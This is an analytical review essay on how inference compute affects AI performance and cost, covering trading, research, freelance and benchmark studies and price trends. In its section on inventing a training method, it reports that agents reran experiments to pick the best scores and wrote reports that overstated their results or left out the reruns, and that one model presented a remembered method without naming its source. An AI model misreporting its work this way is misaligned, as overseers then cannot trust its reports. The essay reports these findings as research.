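This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it may seem, because returns vary so much from day to day. DeepSeek with price data had the largest estimated gain, about 0.06% a day or 16% over a trading year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 18% to a gain of 49%. Even the most precise of the nine comparisons could not rule out a gain of 11% a year, which would be very valuable to an investor. Chen and Wang therefore report no reliable benefit but don't claim that the effect is zero.

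Some of the models also did very little extra reasoning. According to the study's token counts, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote only about 92 reasoning tokens per request at low effort, assuming it wrote none with reasoning off, and each request covered 25 stocks. DeepSeek is a better test because it averaged about 22,000 tokens per request across its low, high and maximum settings, but its maximum setting did not reliably beat no reasoning either.

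Chen and Wang also repeated the test three times on 48 of the dates. With company names removed, GPT-5.6 Luna's daily return at low effort was 0.06 percentage points higher than without reasoning in the first run, 0.07 lower in the second and 0.02 lower in the third. The market data were the same each time, so these differences came from random sampling in the model. DeepSeek did worse at low effort than without reasoning in all three runs, by an average of 0.09 percentage points a day, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Over the full year, it did slightly better at low effort, so the harm may be limited to those 48 dates.

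Market prices already reflect most public news, so there may have been little for any amount of reasoning to find. Consistent with this, 13 of the 18 portfolios at the two lowest effort levels lost money on average. Low effort reduced invalid answers to the news tasks with company names, from 17 to 5 of 964 for GPT and from 54 to 14 for Gemini, but had no reliable effect on returns.

*Quant-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on developing trading strategies, has a similar result. Six of nine models did best at an effort setting below the highest. But there were only 38 runs, or about four settings per model. If effort made no difference, the highest setting would come first by chance for about two of the nine models, and it came first for three. These results are consistent with effort having no effect, so they don't show that high effort is harmful.

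### Inventing a training method

Machine learning research often produces a score, but every measurement is expensive and noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could carry out a whole project of this kind. The agents had to invent a way of training a language model that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

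GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. The figure fell to 15% in a comparison at equal training time that excluded gains Epoch considered out of scope. Epoch's figure for Fable 5 was 2%, which amounts to no useful improvement.

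Both models wrote reports that overstated their results. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left out its own reruns.

Rerunning a method and reporting only the best score inflates the result when the verifier is noisy. If random error in the scores follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs of a worthless method will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level, and the best of 100 runs about 2.5. More computation then raises the reported score without improving the method, so a person has to check the work before using it.

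Newer models did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which had probably been in its training data, and it presented the method without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original paper's score even when given the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble making the idea work even when they had it.

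Owen and Bye did not vary inference compute, so their test can't show whether more would have helped. The test covers a single invention, and Astra's advantage over Sol probably came from remembering the paper. Still, the result is good evidence that a large budget for experiments was not enough for these models.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies judged by human experts. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, again with thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

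### Freelance projects

The best evidence of broad gains comes from the Remote Labor Index. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, from 358 verified freelancers. The projects include architecture, product design, video, music and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

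The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is a rise from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99. Few of these projects can be graded by a simple program, so progress has extended beyond mathematics and code.

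It is much harder to say how much of the rise came from inference compute. By the time of the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety had changed several things together:

- The models were new and ran at a high effort setting.
- They worked on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, which they could operate by looking at the screen and clicking.
- Each project could take up to 24 hours and cost up to $50, or $150 with Fable 5, whose tokens were more expensive.
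- A second agent criticised each result, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

The revision loop is a form of inference scaling that uses a model as the verifier. The Center for AI Safety found that the loop improved results and let agents make use of a larger budget, but its announcement gives no scores for agents without the loop.

The differences between models are somewhat easier to interpret. In nearly the same setup, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Fable 5's larger budget may explain some of its lead, but extra money alone would have had to nearly double Opus 4.8's score to close the gap. In Anthropic's November results, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. Fable 5.2 also costs less per token than Fable 5.1. Better models therefore probably account for much of the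 rise, and tools and inference compute account for an unknown share. Better models may also get more out of the same tools and time, in which case the contributions can't simply be added up.

The agents were no less successful on projects that had taken the professionals longer, which goes against the idea that errors inevitably accumulate over long jobs. The type of work seems to matter more than its length. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming jobs that would take a person hours, but they can't do some short jobs, such as transcribing music.

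At a success rate of 15.8%, a client would have to inspect about six results on average to find an acceptable one, and at 41.3% between two and three. A client who can't judge the results therefore still benefits little from them.

### From mathematics to other subjects

The Remote Labor Index doesn't show that training on mathematics and code caused the improvement elsewhere. Companies don't publish everything they train on, and their data may include many examples of design or office work.

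*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, a 2025 study by Maggie Huan and colleagues, compared more than 20 open models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little in other subjects. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone in two ways. The model also improved on other kinds of task when trained with reinforcement learning, but often got worse at them when trained to imitate worked solutions.

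This suggests that reasoning skills can transfer and that the training method matters. Imitation changed many of the model's word choices in places unrelated to mathematics, while reinforcement learning changed far fewer. But many of the other tasks, such as science questions, also have answers that are easy to check, so the study gives only limited support for transfer to work such as legal analysis. It also concerns training rather than inference compute.

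### Models and rubrics as judges

When no program can grade an answer, developers can ask another model to do it. How well this works depends greatly on the information the judge has. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on data analysis jobs with an average of 33 linked requests each. A model judged the agents' answers by comparing them with known correct ones, which is a fairly easy task, and it agreed with human judges 93% of the time.

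The agents themselves had no such reference. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 48% of the answers right, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the most steps, 170 per job, and scored 42%, while GPT-5.4 took 69 steps and scored 44%. Taking more steps therefore didn't guarantee a higher score, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra steps because the models differ.

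The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index with a judge agent that opened both the AI's work and the professional's. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted roughly 3% of the results from four earlier models, about the same share as people had. But it accepted far too many results from newer models. The last column of the table divides the human acceptance rate by the judge's, which gives the largest share of the judge's acceptances that people could also have accepted.

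| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Judge's acceptances that could be right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An AI judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this. Current agents are weak at operating such programs, so the judge shares some of the weaknesses of the agents it checks. If a developer kept sampling until this judge accepted a result, people would still reject most of the accepted work from these two models.

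The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That doesn't show it is good enough for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's method uses only differences between attempts at the same question, but ranking several attempts by one model is harder than ranking whole models. Training on this judge's marks would also risk reward hacking, because a model could learn to produce good-looking pictures instead of good 3D models.

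Rubrics make the judge's task more definite by giving it a list of criteria to check, such as whether a medical reply mentions a dangerous drug interaction. In their 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as rewards for reinforcement learning and got better results in medicine and science than with a single overall rating from a model. Somebody still has to write a good list, and a model can satisfy every item but miss something that nobody thought to include.

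A high rubric score can also be far from usable work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In a later round with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

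## Deployed systems: benchmark scores plotted against inference compute

In the Remote Labor Index results, the models, tools and budgets all changed together. A curve of one model's scores as its budget grows, with the same tools throughout, comes closer to isolating the effect of inference compute. Most published curves of this kind plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor.

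### Reading a logarithmic axis

The best-known example is the chart OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam rises in nearly a straight line from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute increases. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, reads it as spanning a factor of about 100.

A straight line on such a chart has the formula

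score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the gain from each tenfold increase. For o1, b is about 30 percentage points. Suppose a score of 20% costs one cent per question. Then 50% costs ten cents and 80% costs a dollar, so the first 30 points cost nine extra cents and the next 30 cost 90. A gain of ten points always multiplies the cost by about 2.2. On an ordinary axis, the same data would form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The line also has to bend before it reaches 100%, so a complete curve usually looks like a stretched S.

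Whether such returns are poor depends on how much each point is worth. METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI agents, points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. This can be true of long jobs, for example, because errors compound.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced results for its next reasoning model, o3, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but were then very hard for language models. Versions of o1 had scored between 8% and 32%, while o3 scored 76% at a lower compute setting and 88% at a higher one.

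In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord objected that o1 and o3 had never run at the same budget. Even the lower setting of o3 used more than ten times as much compute as the lowest setting of o1, and the higher setting used more than 1,000 times as much. The higher setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles, which it had not done with o1. The chart therefore couldn't show how much better o3 was at equal cost.

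Ord estimated that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold reduction takes five years, so he took o3's score as a preview of what people could afford around 2030. On this test, costs fell much faster. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle, about 250 times cheaper than Ord's figure for o3 but still about four times the cost of paying a person. Developers had spent the year working on this famous test, so costs may not have fallen as fast elsewhere.

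### Straight lines and brute force

Ord's more general argument is that the shape of o1's curve is no evidence that o1 does anything cleverer than sampling repeatedly. When each equal gain requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, total compute grows exponentially, as it often does when a system just repeats the simplest approach. Brown and colleagues sampled repeatedly in *Large Language Monkeys*, and their coverage curves also look straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 does do something cleverer, but thought OpenAI had published too little data to show it.

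He proposed a steeper slope or a higher plateau as better signs of progress than a curve that only moves to the left. A leftward shift means the new model needs less compute by a constant factor, which helps little when the compute required grows exponentially. Alpha-beta pruning, a classic method in game-playing programs, shows how much a steeper slope can help. It skips moves that can't affect the final choice and, at its best, halves the exponent, so a search of a trillion positions shrinks to about a million.

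OpenAI's announcement allows a rough comparison of slopes. On the AIME, voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by four points, or about two points per tenfold increase in compute. Longer reasoning in o1 gained 30 points for the same increase, which suggests that o1 did much better than sampling and voting. But voting discards correct answers that come up rarely, so a fairer measure of brute force would be GPT-4o's coverage, which OpenAI did not report.

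A straight line can also arise without brute force, because the slope depends on the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that take a person one, ten, 100 and 1,000 minutes, and an agent needs 10,000 tokens for each minute of human work. A budget of 10,000 tokens per task gives a score of 25%, 100,000 gives 50%, a million gives 75% and ten million gives 100%. These points form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, although the agent uses the same number of tokens per minute of human work throughout. A person's scores on the same test under increasing time limits would also form a straight line.

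A human curve on the same chart is a useful reference. The Forethought essay includes one from METR for machine-learning research tasks, on which people improved much faster with extra time than 2024 language models did. In its 2026 note, METR still draws human curves that flatten less than agents' curves, and describes this as accurate for most tasks today. For the same money, agents do better than people at small budgets but worse at large ones.

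### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

In October 2025 Ord argued that most of the improvement from ordinary models to reasoning models came from using more inference compute. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed 3.7 was built from. He drew a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at different token budgets and measured how far the older model fell below it. That gap is the benefit of reinforcement learning at an equal number of tokens. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer chains of thought.

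| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer chains used up to 30 times as many tokens. The data came from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, in which Anson Ho and Arden Berg attributed about half of the gain to training. They measured the benefit of training by turning off the reasoning model's thinking. But the model still wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's, so part of the gain they attributed to training came from extra inference.

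Anthropic may have changed more than the reinforcement learning between the two models Ord compares, though Ord replies that any other improvement to the starting model would make the true effect of reinforcement learning even smaller. A deeper problem with the comparison is that the effects of training and longer reasoning depend on each other. Suppose the older model scores 40% on a test and would still score 40% with 30 times as many tokens, because it hasn't learned to use them. The trained model scores 46% with short answers and 74% with long ones. How the 34-point gain is divided then depends on which change is made first. Ord's method adds training first, so it attributes 28 of the points to longer reasoning. If longer reasoning is added first, all 34 points are attributed to training.

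This objection matters less for the cost of using a model. Customers pay for the longer chains on every question, whatever made them useful, and Ord's main concern was that inference scaling turns a one-time training cost into a recurring one.

Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. In o1's launch charts, a hundredfold increase in training raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope of the inference curve. Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore gave about the same gain as three times as much inference. Such increases added little to total training compute while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text, increases the total by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute,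 another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that the leading companies were close to that point and that later gains would have to come mainly from inference.

One reply is that pre-training also has diminishing returns. Each early generation of GPT models took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. A logarithmic curve therefore isn't unique to inference scaling, though a company can spread the cost of training over billions of answers, while it pays for inference on each one.

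Companies can also turn expensive reasoning into training data. A developer lets a model reason at length about a million questions, keeps the good answers and trains the next model on them. If one attempt per question costs a dollar, the developer pays a million dollars once, and the next model may reach the same answers with far fewer tokens. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained smaller models on R1's outputs. The developer needs some way to tell which answers are good, so the method works best on problems that are easy to check.

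Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for signs of this in public data. Companies increasingly train smaller models on more text, which makes it cheaper to generate long reasoning in bulk, but outsiders can't see how much of that reasoning goes back into training.

Ruiloba Portilla's benchmark data also show how far inference compute can replace training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. (He gives the ratio as 1.4 factors of ten, which would be 25-fold.) The trade-off varied with the task. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model gained about five times as much from each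 additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Progress over time was mixed by Ord's criteria. Each half-year's new models scored higher at the same token budget, and on most tests they could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. But the slopes showed no consistent trend, and the curves still flattened in every period. These trends are rough because each point averages the ten best models at that budget, so different parts of a curve may come from different models.

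### Larger tasks and a larger share of the human cost

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects that rising inference costs per task have two very different causes. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he separates spending more because the task is larger from spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. An example with invented prices shows the difference:

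| System | Task | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | One hour of work | $100 | $2 | 2% |
| New model A | Eight hours of work | $800 | $16 | 2% |
| New model B | Eight hours of work | $800 | $400 | 50% |

Model A costs eight times as much per task as the older model, but only because it does eight times as much work. Developers could repeat this kind of progress many times without making AI more expensive than people. Model B has used up most of its cost advantage, and would cost as much as a person if its cost doubled once more. Greenblatt uses the term inference scaling only for the kind of increase seen in Model B.

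He expects a given model's costs to grow in proportion to task length up to some point, and much faster beyond it. For tasks that are easy to check, he suggests that each eightfold increase in compute might double the length of task a model can complete. The AI's cost as a percentage of the human cost then quadruples with every doubling in length. If it starts at 2%, it rises to 8%, 32% and then 128%, so a person is cheaper after three doublings.

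Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from new models that extended the proportional range. He thought gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was probably an exception, where developers spent much more relative to human cost. His charts illustrate this view with made-up data, so they are not evidence for it.

Both accounts can be true. One fixed model may show the diminishing returns that Ord describes, while each new model handles longer tasks at the same share of the human cost. But if Ord is right about the source of recent progress, better results will keep pushing the cost of AI toward or above that of human work. If Greenblatt is right, the cost per task can grow enormously while AI stays just as cheap relative to people. To tell which is happening, researchers need to know how token use grows with task length.

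### Agents with budgets of millions of tokens

In June 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called on developers to plot benchmark scores against inference compute instead of publishing single numbers. METR cites his criticism and agrees that a score at one fixed budget is enough only if the curve has flattened by that budget.

The most thorough set of such curves is in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested three generations each of Claude and GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple agent software and made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one, the software reported whether each submitted answer was correct. In the other, it only confirmed that the answer was saved.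 A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the software summarised earlier text whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens.

The next table shows the average gain when the researchers raised the budget from the largest in common use to their own limit. The last column converts that gain to a gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
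|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

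Terminal-Bench scores seem to rise little, but the budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

The scoring method overstates the success a user would see. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful once any submitted answer was correct, so their curves measure something close to coverage and can never fall. In the condition without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

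Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models submit more answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was correct, and by nine when they weren't. Someone asking a real question of this kind doesn't know the answer, so they can't give that feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues also examined how newer models had improved, adding a set of 71 hacking exercises from AISI. Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks, counting a task as solved only if the model solved it in at least two runs. They solved those tasks more consistently on five benchmarks and needed fewer output tokens on four, all except FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Because the budgets were equal, these improvements came from better models. This counts against the idea that progress after 2025 would come mainly from larger budgets,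 although the newer models also gained the most from large budgets.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) relates token use to human working time. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking exercises, researchers recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. This minimum grew roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long took about five to ten times as many tokens. This is the best available evidence for Greenblatt's proportional range.

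The fitted exponents may understate how fast token use grows. AISI's round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week imply much faster growth. The minimum is also taken across different models. If newer models solved most of the long tasks and used fewer tokens, token use would grow more slowly across the whole set than for any one model.

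Estimates of how long a task the best models can complete are less favourable. AISI measures hacking exercises by how long they take a human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about two hours to about 14. The limit rose twentyfold but task length only about sevenfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled. By this measure, most of the extra tokens went into longer tasks, but some of the increase was inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense. These token counts are upper limits, and agents finish many tasks with far fewer.

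The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of progress was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models have the greatest advantage. One simulated company network would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

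A curve drawn through results from different agents is much harder to interpret, because the agents differ in their software as well as their models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives an example from a web-browsing test. Browser-Use, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, scored 40% at a total cost of $1,577, while SeeAct, an agent running GPT-5, scored 42% for $171. A line through these two points would slope downward mostly because the two systems differ, not because spending more lowers the score.

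Even a single agent's curve depends on how researchers measure it. McFadyen and colleagues recorded progress during long runs and counted the tasks solved at each point. METR warns that separate runs with different limits can give different results, because an agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day. The first day of a week-long run may therefore understate what the agent could do with a one-day limit.

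### Compute extrapolation

A curve may keep rising to 50 million tokens because the developer trained the model on tasks that long, or because the model learned from shorter tasks and kept improving beyond that length. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls the second case compute extrapolation. A model that can extrapolate can use a month's worth of compute without first being trained on month-long projects.

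To define compute extrapolation, Tillman sets the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar amounts of compute at N, where 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. The largest amount used on any training task would be a poor boundary, because one unusually long task teaches a model very little. Suppose a developer trains a model on 9,900 tasks of 10,000 tokens each and one task of a million tokens. The long task accounts for 1% of the tokens, so N is 10,000 tokens. If performance still improves at 100,000 tokens per task, the model shows compute extrapolation, even though it was trained on one longer task.

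Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the trend below N predicts. For example, if a model scores 50% at N and the trend predicts 60% at ten times N, an actual score of 55% gives a slope of 0.5.

Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had little or no ability of this kind. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's accuracy dropped in longer chains, which fits this view. The drop began at lengths R1 had seen in training, so more compute stopped helping even within that range.

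He thinks that companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some subjects. AISI's hacking tests show a change at about the same time. Earlier models tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes, so they soon stopped improving, whatever their budget. According to AISI, models released since November 2025 can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times as large. On MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not make. The work would have taken a human engineer weeks.

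These results show that models now benefit from far more compute than before, but they can't show that the models are extrapolating beyond the compute used in training, because companies don't publish N, the amount used per training task. AISI's curves would look the same if a developer had started training on runs of 50 million tokens in late 2025. The clearest case of extrapolation is still Brösamle and Eckstein's small Sudoku model, which relied on regular summaries and whose training data are known.

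Summaries may also explain how a general-purpose agent could extrapolate. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the model never had to work with much more than 130,000 tokens at once, however long the run. Each part of the run could therefore resemble a training task even if the whole did not. This works only if the model can tell from a summary whether it is making progress, so Tillman expects higher ceilings in mathematics and hacking, where partial success is easy to recognise, than in subjects where it isn't. The flat curves on HealthBench are consistent with this, although the test uses short conversations, where a longer run may have little to add.

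## Deployed systems: what a given performance costs in money

A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every question the model ever answers, but pays for inference again on each question. If training costs T dollars, the model answers Q questions and each answer takes c dollars of computation, an answer costs on average

T/Q + c.

Suppose two models give equally good answers. One cost $1 billion to train and answers a question for one cent. The other cost $100 million to train but needs a longer chain of thought, so each answer costs four cents.

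| Questions answered | $1 billion of training, short answers | $100 million of training, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.01 | $0.14 |
| 30 billion | $0.043 | $0.043 |
| 1 trillion | $0.011 | $0.040 |

Long reasoning costs less than extra training if the model answers fewer than 30 billion questions. It therefore suits rare and valuable questions, while extra training suits a chatbot that answers similar questions all day. Customers see only the price, which competition can push down towards c, the marginal cost of answering a question, because the training money is already spent and can be recovered only through sales.

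### Smaller models trained for longer

Developers who expect heavy inference can plan for it before training. Roberts and colleagues studied how in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it k times takes about 2Nk. They set a limit on each:

- 6ND ≤ training budget
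- 2Nk ≤ inference budget

Within the same two limits, a developer can make the model a tenth the size, train it on ten times as much text and draw ten times as many samples. The usual training rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, ignores the cost of inference and recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training on much more text than that is called overtraining.

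Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then compared the best models at equal budgets. One test was LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The token and sample counts below follow from the two limits.

| | Best model under the usual rule | Best overtrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 455 million | 37 million |
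| Training tokens | 9.4 billion | 115 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 21 | 3,100 |
| Samples per question | 2 | 27 |
| Coverage | 27.3% | 49.9% |

The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, and they kept their lead on the three tasks for which the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

The models are very small and the tasks are simple, and some of the scores are tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on school science questions. The scores also measure coverage, so a user would get the full benefit only with a free and perfect verifier. The inference limit counts one forward pass per sample, which leaves out long chains of thought. Because the two limits are separate, a developer can't use the result to decide how to divide a single budget between training and inference. The best split depends on the number of questions, as in the first table.

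The general direction matches what companies do. Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter. A smaller model is cheaper to run even if it answers each question only once.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord's concern about recurring costs that a given capability gets five to ten times cheaper each year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Customers still pay for every use, but soon pay much less for the same performance.

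To measure such a fall, researchers have to hold performance constant. One measure, which METR calls "expenditure at fixed score", is the minimum cost of reaching a chosen score with a given model. It is finite only for models that can reach that score, so cheap models that never do don't count.

The most detailed estimate is from Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI covering five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each chosen score, Roodman finds the cheapest way to reach it at different dates. The main series uses a score of 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). The study measures the cost per question. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, compared prices per token and so ignored how many tokens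 each model used.

Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives the variation around that average:

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
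| When a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. The cost fell about 80-fold per year, which is close to the rate for scores that models have only recently reached.

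Some of the saving seems to have come from Luna using fewer tokens. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) lists an earlier lightweight model at $1.25 per million output tokens, and at that price Luna's $0.0004 would buy at most 320 tokens. Unless Luna is far cheaper per token, it reached this score with a very short chain of thought or none, so its training had replaced reasoning that o3 had to write out.

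Roodman and Bye warn that their numbers are not exact and that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The average also hides sudden changes. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

### What the price data can't separate

Better chips explain only part of the 13-fold fall. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, which leaves an almost ninefold fall unexplained. Chips may contribute more than this, because memory and communication also limit inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If performance per dollar improved faster by the same ratio, chips would still leave about a fivefold fall unexplained.

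The rest could come from better training, smaller networks, shorter reasoning, more efficient software or lower profit margins, and prices alone can't show how much each contributed. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition lowers the price. Selling below cost would also make AI look more efficient than it is. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that several indexes of token prices fell steeply in the months before October 2026, which raised doubts about demand. Any price cuts caused by weak demand would not reflect better technology.

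Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices fell much more slowly. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year, and the price per token at constant quality fell by 52%. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

Roodman tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index averages over the models on sale. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model after every release could see costs fall at roughly Roodman's rate, but one who keeps using the same product could see almost no reduction.

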